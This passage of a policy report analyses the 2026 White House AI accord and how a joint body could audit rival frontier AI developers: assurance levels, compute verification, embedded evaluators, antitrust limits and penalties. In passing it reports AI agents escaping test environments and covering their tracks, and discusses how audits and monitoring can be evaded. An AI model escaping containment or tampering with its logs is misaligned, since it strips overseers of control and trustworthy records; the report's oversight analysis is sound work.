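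A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have protected its weights well but withheld the details because describing its defences could help an attacker. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that keeps its promise in secret from one that ignores it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. For weight security, disclosure to an auditor bound by confidentiality could work better than a public report.

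### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

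The text fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of it. Every company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
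- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that faults are fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The internal controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they were committed to the measures whether or not anyone required them.

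The president signed the accord, but it creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles with voluntary commitments, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The accord is therefore a public pledge. A court would have trouble treating it as a contract because the signatories did not define "robust" controls or an "independent" auditor and set no dates.

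Nothing in the accord lets one signatory inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". The accord's only joint element is regular meetings on standards. These could lead to a joint body, especially as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on one, but a company can decline to follow any proposed standard it dislikes.

The administration created a task force to follow up. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC chairman's role may matter because his agency is the one that could pursue a company for misleading customers about its audits. But on the day of the signing, Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

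*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work, and commissioned a report on AI risks that will cover model control and accountability. The period ends around 12 February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. However, the accord gives it no means of punishing such a failure.

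### Dates without penalties

On 3 December 2026, task force members met representatives of the six companies and set the accord's first deadlines. The table's wording comes from the White House statement, as CNA (2026) quoted it.

| Deadline | What the companies are to do | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed to" |
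| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The dates help, because from 1 January 2027 anyone can ask a company to name its auditor, and a failure to answer would be informative. That makes the accord easier to check than the Seoul commitments on outside involvement. But there is no penalty for missing a date, and the weakest wording covers the board committee, the part of a company best placed to overrule its managers.

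Each company has four weeks to hire an auditor but another month to write the minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. An auditor that starts in January would therefore have no agreed standard to test against, or might help write one and later have to judge its own work. Six companies would also be competing for the same few qualified auditors.

### Why this is not a joint audit

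Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, agrees the scope with it, and receives the report through its own board, so the audits are not joint. National Law Review points out that the signatories set no qualifications for auditors, no test methods and no duty to publish the results. Two auditors could therefore reach the same favourable conclusion about two companies after doing very different amounts of work. A company with a specific suspicion about a rival could not ask for an audit of that rival or see the findings of one.

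A company that chooses its own auditor can get a more lenient report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the company's safeguards have a serious weakness, and each of three candidate auditors has a 60 per cent chance of treating it as serious under the auditor's own methods. If the company picks one at random, the chance of a critical report is 60 per cent. If it first discusses methods with all three and hires the most lenient, the chance falls to about 22 per cent (0.6³), assuming their judgements are independent, because all three would have to object. Accountants call this opinion shopping. A joint body could prevent it by assigning the auditor itself, or by requiring all three to use one method.

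The accord probably makes a joint audit body somewhat easier to build, though it does none of that body's work. A developer that has named a responsible team, kept records of its controls and admitted one outside auditor would find a second audit cheaper. The board committees might also come to want a common standard, because without one, a director who receives a report can't tell how its results compare with the rest of the industry.

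### A permanent secretariat for the AI summits

No institution looked after the Seoul commitments, because each country that hosts an AI summit sets the agenda and then hands over to the next host. Britain concentrated on safety, France on investment and public benefit, and India on development. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco et al., 2025) considers how to give the meetings more continuity. One option in this debate is a small permanent secretariat, which could keep a register of each promise and its deadline, ask every company for evidence a few months before a summit, and publish the answers.

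Such an office would be cheap to staff. If twenty companies each made eight promises, the register would have 160 entries. At two days for a careful check of each, the work would take 320 working days, or less than two years of one person's time. Governments already have a partial model. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes companies' reports on how they follow a voluntary code that the G7 governments drew up in 2023. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025. However, the OECD does not verify the reports, and companies can choose not to submit one.

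A secretariat is less certain to improve compliance. The African Union already had a permanent commission when Kagame made his report, and ASEAN's secretariat collects reports but must not single out a member. The G20, a group of large economies, has no permanent secretariat, yet a research group at the University of Toronto has found that its members comply with about 70 per cent of the summit commitments the group examines. That figure overstates compliance a little, since the researchers select priority commitments and give half marks for partial compliance. Still, governments can evidently carry out summit commitments without a secretariat when outsiders track compliance and the governments want the results anyway.

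The secretariat's mandate would matter more than its existence. The secretariat would have to publish the names of companies that missed a deadline, without needing permission from the host government or the companies. Several governments would probably object, because reporting a national champion's missed deadline just before a summit would embarrass the host. If so, independent groups such as SaferAI or the Midas Project may keep better records than an official body could, although they cannot compel a company to hand over evidence it wants to keep private.

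### Whether soft commitments harden

Defenders of voluntary promises argue that they are a first stage, and that law follows once companies and governments have learned what works. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called that year's commitments "an important bridge to government action". Government action did follow in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on his first day in office in January 2025.

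The Seoul promises have done better. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks of the kind they promised in 2024, and the EU's code of practice for the most capable models contains a similar commitment. In both cases legislators could copy a format that the leading companies had already accepted, which made it hard to raise the usual objection that the rules weren't feasible. OpenAI itself uses this argument in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which counts the voluntary commitments to the White House among the existing building blocks for federal rules and proposes turning recent state laws into national ones. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls this approach "reverse federalism".

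Voluntary texts can also become binding very quickly after an accident. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on how states should warn one another of a radioactive release. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. By September governments had adopted a binding convention on early notification, which took effect in October. They moved quickly partly because the guidelines had already settled many of the details. The AI accord leaves nearly every detail open, so it would be much less useful as a draft for binding rules in a similar emergency.

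These successes overstate how often soft commitments become law, because people remember the ones that did and forget those that lapsed. Soft commitments may also become law too slowly. Suppose that each year a voluntary commitment has a 15 per cent chance of becoming law and a 10 per cent chance of being abandoned, and otherwise continues. It then has a 60 per cent chance of eventually becoming law, but only a 35 per cent chance of doing so within three years. Although a trade rule can wait a decade, a safeguard for a frontier model may be obsolete before anyone can enforce it.

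A voluntary promise can also delay a law by making it seem unnecessary. Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. At the signing, Zuckerberg called the accord only a start, while Trump praised the industry's "self-policing". The text is compatible with both positions because its sentence on codifying the measures sets no date and commits nobody to propose a bill. The evidence from 2023 suggests that whether voluntary promises become binding depends heavily on who holds office, and that a duty based on an executive order can end in a day.

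The founders of a joint audit body could avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the transition from voluntary to binding audits into the membership contract. During the first year, for instance, the secretariat would publish any refusal of an audit. From the second year, a refusal would breach the contract, with no further vote or signature needed. Under the accord, a company can keep the arrangement voluntary simply by waiting, but under this contract it would have to persuade the other members to agree to an amendment.

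## How competitors could be audited without exposing their secrets

Suppose the members have ordered an audit of developer A, whose AI agent escaped from a test environment. The auditors will need to see much of what A most wants to keep from developer B: how it trains its models, how much computing power it has, what it has not released and where its defences are weak. Even a heavily edited report can give some of this away. When METR published a study of Anthropic's research speed in November 2026, readers learned that the company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A competitor could use those dates to guess when Anthropic would release its next model.

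### One audit, step by step

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public procedure for examining a frontier developer. Its 48 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose main work is assessing AI models. They know the practical difficulties, but they would also gain from more demand for audits. The procedure was written for outside auditors examining one company at a time, so the table adapts it to a joint body.

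| Step | What a rival could learn | What the target could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | That an incident happened, and roughly when | The original logs |
| Scope | The names of unreleased models and internal tools | Systems the auditors do not know about |
| Choice of auditor | What kind of problem the body suspects | Its own ties to a candidate |
| Access | Training methods, computing capacity, security gaps | Model internals, customer data, the best-informed staff |
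| Testing | The model's weak points | The version or settings actually in use |
| Draft finding | A flaw that nobody has fixed yet | Permission to cite confidential evidence |
| Target's reply | Planned fixes and release dates | Facts that support the finding |
| Final report | The target's rate of progress | Evidence, through redaction |
| Circulation | Whatever readers of the full version pass on | The full version, from everyone but its own board |

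An independent panel could read the raw traces and tell the members voting on B's request whether the suspicion is credible, so the members would not need to see the traces themselves. A should have to preserve its records as soon as it learns of the request. The AI itself may also tamper with the records. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during their break-ins in the summer of 2026. Members should therefore copy agents' logs to storage that the agents cannot alter.

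If an audit's scope is too narrow, its report can be true but misleading. Brundage and colleagues give several examples. Auditors may examine a well-behaved public product and miss an internal model with wider permissions. They may test one configuration just before the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company may guard its public interface well while leaving its model weights easy to steal. In A's case, the scope should cover every system that could reach the test environment in the weeks before the escape. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen the scope as problems emerge. But rivals might welcome a search of everything A owns, so auditors should need the panel's permission to go beyond the original suspicion.

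The secretariat would then choose an auditor, and A could object to anyone with a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the audited company, but would let other team members own shares if they disclosed them, because a complete ban might leave too few experts. A joint body's rule needs to also cover shares in rival developers, since an auditor with shares in B has a reason to be harsh on A.

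To give auditors access, the body could borrow a method from mergers, where a buyer has to check a competitor's records before the deal is complete. A "clean team" reads the sensitive documents in a closed data room, and its members stay out of any decision where that information would give their side an advantage. Auditors could similarly work at the developer's offices, on its devices. A more experimental method also protects the auditor's secrets. The developer loads its model and the auditor loads its test questions into a sealed area of a chip, which releases only the results both sides agreed to share. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

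If A refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditors draw an adverse inference and count the refusal against A. Someone has to judge whether the reason is good. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company could fit almost any refusal under one of those grounds. An arbitrator who could see the disputed item and rule within days would make them much harder to abuse.

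The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check whether the developer's own work supports its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. Confirmatory assessments expose more of the developer's records, but random sampling can limit that exposure. If 1 per cent of A's agent sessions show the fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. If A chooses the sample, the chance could be zero. The auditors also have to keep their test questions secret from A.

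Too little time can weaken a test as much as too little access. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

The audited developer then receives a draft so that it can correct errors, but it may also press for softer conclusions. Publishing both the draft and the final version would show readers what changed. METR did this after reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Because Anthropic planned to revise the report, METR (2026) released its original review, an updated review and an account of the differences. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had also seen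 five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the audited company's board, the relevant executives and sometimes a regulator. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. A rival developer should get no more than the public does, except a warning about any flaw its own models might share.

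How much redaction matters depends heavily on the subject of the audit. In 2025 METR compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). In November 2026 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its study of research speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public therefore had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. In a study of research speed, the evidence is largely the trade secret. An audit of A's escaped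 agent would rely more on logs and managers' decisions, so A should be able to protect its methods without removing key evidence from the report.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical time and access | What auditors could conclude | What they could miss | Cost |
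|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, with queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a given danger | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with safety documents, samples of logs, records of computing use and interviews across the company | The company followed its policy in the areas sampled | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
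| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, with full access to models, staff and safety-related messages | The company made no undeclared training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | The company complied, even if it had been trying to cheat | Unknown evasion techniques and compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

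They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon.

The lower levels suit routine audits much better than investigations of a suspicion like B's. At AAL-1 the auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, but B's complaint is that A's statement was false. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A hid the failure, and that auditors never accuse an honest company. If the audit has a 10 per cent chance of detecting concealment, a clean report lowers B's estimate only to 47 per cent. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, a clean report lowers the estimate to 33 per cent, and if it is 90 per cent, to 9 per cent.

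B therefore needs some of AAL-3's powers before the full level is feasible. The body could give its auditors the right to see any record and interview any employee, but only about the escape and only for a few months. A would expose far less than under permanent monitoring, and the auditors would not depend on the records A chose to show them. Twelve routine audits a year at AAL-2 would cost at least $12 million, four times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025.

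### Checking claims about training

Auditors at the higher levels need to know what a company did with its computers without relying on its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concerns agreements between states, but a joint audit body could use the same tools.

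Much of the hardware audit is bookkeeping. If developer A owns 100,000 AI chips, it has 3 million chip-days to use in a 30-day month. If declared training and customer traffic account for 2.4 million and idle time for 0.5 million, A still has to explain 100,000 chip-days. To support its account of a training run, A can save copies of the model at regular intervals and give the auditors a digital fingerprint of each. A fingerprint does not reveal the model, but it would expose any later change to the saved copy. The auditors choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals in a secure room and compare the results with the saved copies, allowing for small differences in the chips' arithmetic.

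These methods would be most useful if the members promised to pause or limit training, because a rival cannot observe such a pause from outside. Auditors could learn little from them about whether a model is safe, and the methods fail if A has chips that the auditors do not know about. Baker and colleagues warned that many of the necessary technologies did not exist yet or had not been rigorously tested. Ben Harack and colleagues were more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluding that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative technical advances.

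### Rivals as testers

The simplest arrangement is for competitors to test each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Each company found faults in the other's models. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, although they made fewer false statements as a result. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but judged o3 at least as well behaved as Claude. A favourable finding like this is fairly credible, because a competitor would gain by withholding it. OpenAI said the results supported its research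 priorities and confirmed the strength of its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

The exercise protected secrets mainly because neither company inspected the other's training records, security or unreleased models. The tests therefore reached AAL-1 at most and could not have settled B's complaint. They also depended on goodwill. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of use, though it said it would still allow safety testing. Companies that test each other regularly may also learn to go easy on each other. Mutual testing is a good way to share methods, but these limits make it a weak way to investigate a suspected breach.

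### Auditors who work for the joint body

If the body employs the auditors, one organisation can apply the same method to every member, and no rival has to see another's records. METR did something similar between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when it assessed the risk that AI agents might operate beyond human control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). It wrote a private report for each company and a public report on all four. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published but had no editorial control. METR said the public report noted any redactions that were important to its conclusions.

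This pilot is the best evidence that competitors can submit to a common assessment without showing each other their files. But all four took part voluntarily, so it does not show what would happen if one objected. A mistake in a shared auditor's method would affect every report, so the body could ask a different evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests each year. Using a separate team for each member would reduce the risk of leaks.

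### Licensed firms and the choice of referee

Each developer could also hire a government-licensed outside firm, which supporters call an independent verification organisation (IVO). The government would set the safety outcomes, and IVOs would compete to certify developers against them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the non-profit Fathom turned a similar proposal by Dean Ball into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency and can update their standards faster.

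Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several attempts to put this into law. California's SB 813 would protect developers from some lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The institute says the bill failed in this year's session, but Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it. The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and it does not appear to have become law. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

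The institute objects that developers would usually choose and pay the firms that certify them. A firm that falls below the licence's minimum standard can lose its business, but a developer could still pick the most lenient firm above that minimum. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

Insurance works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion accident and a 0.1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The insurer's expected cost is $11 million a year, only $1 million of it from the disaster. The expected harm to society is $110 million a year, $100 million of it from the disaster. The insurer would therefore have little reason to pay for a thorough search for catastrophic risks.

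A joint body could instead license several firms, assign one to each audit at random and pay it from the common fund. This would keep the extra capacity that private firms offer, and SAFA's reported plan to certify auditors could be a start. The developer being audited should be able to reject at most one firm, because otherwise it could keep rejecting firms until it got a lenient one.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

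On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Both companies then sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, the six METR staff it has admitted cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio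 more access after the review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on Mother Jones and on the terms that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, six people | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
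| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Not stated | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

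These agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the question a joint audit would most often have to answer.

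Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If an engineer at developer A told auditors working under these terms that managers knew about the failing safeguards, readers might learn only that A had declined to confirm an unspecified statement.

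### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that talking to METR was part of his job, and that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he did so, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes both Korbak and Wang. According to KJZZ, Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing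 any company secrets.

OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also said the company was completing contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

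OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The contracts it promised followed in November, which counts against the fear that it would abandon outside assessment altogether. But the rules for Apollo may still discourage employees from speaking to its assessors. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A joint body could avoid such disputes by stating in writing what employees may tell its auditors. It could also require a member to show its evidence to an independent panel before dismissing anyone over contact with an auditor.

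### What competitors may tell each other

Secrecy between members also has a legal purpose. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, limiting output or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Exchanging information can itself be unlawful if it weakens competition, and can also be evidence of a secret agreement.

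The risk depends mostly on what the companies exchange:

- Warnings about security flaws, test methods and past accidents carry fairly little risk, because they reveal little about future competition.
- Detailed audit results carry more risk if they disclose a rival's costs, computing capacity or unreleased models.
- Prices, customer plans and future release dates are the most dangerous subjects, particularly when only a few companies lead the market.
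- An agreement to delay releases together could look like a limit on output.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that they could not justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A joint body would be easier to defend legally if it tested models against a published standard and each developer then decided for itself when to release.

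Letting rivals judge one another also creates a legal risk. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a company's executive helped get a standards committee to issue a letter that cast doubt on the safety of a competitor's boiler device. The company's salespeople then used the letter against the competitor. The Court held the engineering society liable, although it had not approved the scheme. If B's employees could write or influence the findings on A, the joint body might face a similar claim.

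OpenAI believes the companies do not need a waiver from competition law to cooperate on safety. That is plausible for common tests and warnings about security flaws, but less so for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's opinion does not bind the Justice Department, the FTC or a private company that sues for triple damages. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but no such letter about SAFA appears to be public. A request for one would have to describe who sees each audit report and whether members may discuss release dates. SAFA's founders have not yet explained either point in public.

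## Refusal, breach and withdrawal

Suppose the auditors find that developer A hid that its safeguards had been failing for weeks, and the joint body orders it to pay a penalty. A joined voluntarily, so it can pay, refuse or resign. The body can therefore collect at most roughly what A would lose by resigning.

### The largest penalty a member will accept

Let g be a member's gain from a hidden breach, such as from releasing a model before its safeguards work. Let q be the probability that the body detects the breach, and S the penalty if it does. If the member keeps the gain either way, a breach is worth g − qS on average, so the member has no incentive to breach when qS is at least g.

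A member that is free to leave can escape a penalty S by resigning, but it then loses V, the value of its membership. It will resign rather than accept a penalty larger than V, so its loss after detection is the smaller of S and V. Raising S above V therefore does not add deterrence. If q is the probability of detection and g is the gain from the breach, a voluntary body can deter the breach only if qV is at least g.

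If a developer would gain $200 million from a breach and the body would detect it with probability 0.4, membership must be worth at least $500 million (200/0.4) to deter it. If membership is worth only $300 million, the expected loss from a breach is at most $120 million, even if the rules allow a fine of $1 billion, because the developer can withdraw instead of paying. The required value falls to $250 million if better auditing raises the detection probability to 0.8, but rises to $2 billion if a light audit finds only one hidden breach in ten.

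A deposit can make up some of the difference. If membership is worth $300 million and each member has also placed $200 million with a trustee, a member that resigns to avoid a penalty loses $500 million. An honest member would get its deposit back with interest, so the deposit would cost it fairly little. The contract would also need a notice period long enough to finish any open audit and a clause that keeps penalties payable after a member leaves.

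Refusing an audit is easier to detect than a hidden breach, but the body can easily set the penalty for refusal too low. If an audit would expose A's breach with probability 0.9 and the penalty for the breach is $500 million, A expects to lose $450 million by letting the auditors in. If refusing costs $100 million, A will refuse. The penalty for refusal should therefore be about as large as the penalty for the suspected breach.

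Large penalties also put honest members at risk. If auditors wrongly find a breach in 2 per cent of years, a $500 million penalty costs an honest member $10 million a year on average. An independent appeal panel would lower that figure, and developers would probably want one before agreeing to penalties this large.

### What the inequality leaves out

Customers and investors may punish a developer for a breach whether or not it stays in the body. If the lost reputation would cost the developer $100 million, membership in the main example needs to be worth only $400 million. But a developer that expects a scandal also has more reason to hide evidence of the breach.

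V depends largely on how long a company expects to keep dealing with the body. If membership brings the company $50 million a year indefinitely, and it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, V is $500 million. If the company expects to be so far ahead in three years that it will no longer need the body, V is only about $124 million. The body would then have the least influence over the developer closest to a decisive lead.

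The inequality also compares the penalty only with the company's gain, not with the harm to victims. A developer that caused $100 billion of damage probably could not pay for it, and no penalty would undo a release of dangerous biological knowledge. The gain may also be too large for the penalty to outweigh. If a secret training run would give a developer a lead worth $50 billion, membership would have to be worth $125 billion to deter it at the same detection rate. The body needs checks before the training run or the release to prevent breaches of this kind.

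### Sanctions and who controls them

The body could raise the cost of a breach, or of leaving, in seven main ways.

| Sanction | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The secretariat | Customers may not care |
| Expulsion | The members | It costs little if membership brings few benefits |
| Dearer insurance, or none | Insurers | Large developers can bear ordinary losses themselves |
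| Loss of liability protection | Legislators and courts | A statute must first create the protection |
| Customers' purchasing rules | Governments and large companies that buy AI | Buyers may make an exception for the best model |
| Loss of computing power | Cloud companies and chip makers | Many suppliers compete with developers or invest in them |
| Loss of permission to sell | Governments | It usually takes legislation |

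The body's only sanctions are publicity and expulsion, and expulsion matters only if insurers, buyers or governments treat members better than other developers. FINRA can put a brokerage firm out of business by expelling it, because federal law requires most such firms to belong to FINRA. An insurance arrangement gives the American nuclear operators' industry body some similar influence.

Purchasing rules look like the most promising sanction that needs no new law. Suppose buyers who require the joint body's certificate spend $2 billion a year with A, and A keeps a quarter of that as profit. Losing the certificate for a year would cost A $500 million, enough to deter the breach in the main example. OpenAI included a purchasing requirement in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the requirement depends on test methods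 that do not exist yet. Buyers would also have to keep to the rule when the best model on the market lacked a certificate.

Losing computing power would hurt a developer more, because it cannot train or run its models without chips. But chip makers and cloud companies would have to turn away some of their largest customers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang seems unlikely to volunteer, since according to ETV Bharat he regards AI safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. Google both competes with Anthropic and sells it computing power, so if Google cut Anthropic off on the joint body's orders, it would be hard to tell enforcement from an attack on a rival.

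Competition law limits the members' power to expel one another. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled a member without a hearing. The US Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, but indicated that an expulsion could be if the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential to competition. A joint body's penalties will deter members only if membership is valuable, but the more valuable membership is, the harder an expulsion will be to defend in court. The body should therefore guarantee members a hearing and written reasons.

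### The West African withdrawals

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) imposed heavy penalties on three members, which then left. It has had a protocol on democracy since 2001. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020 and 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger in July 2023. ECOWAS suspended all three countries and imposed sanctions (Ejime, 2026, *ECOWAS, AES Commit to Cooperation and Mutual Respect Despite Split*).

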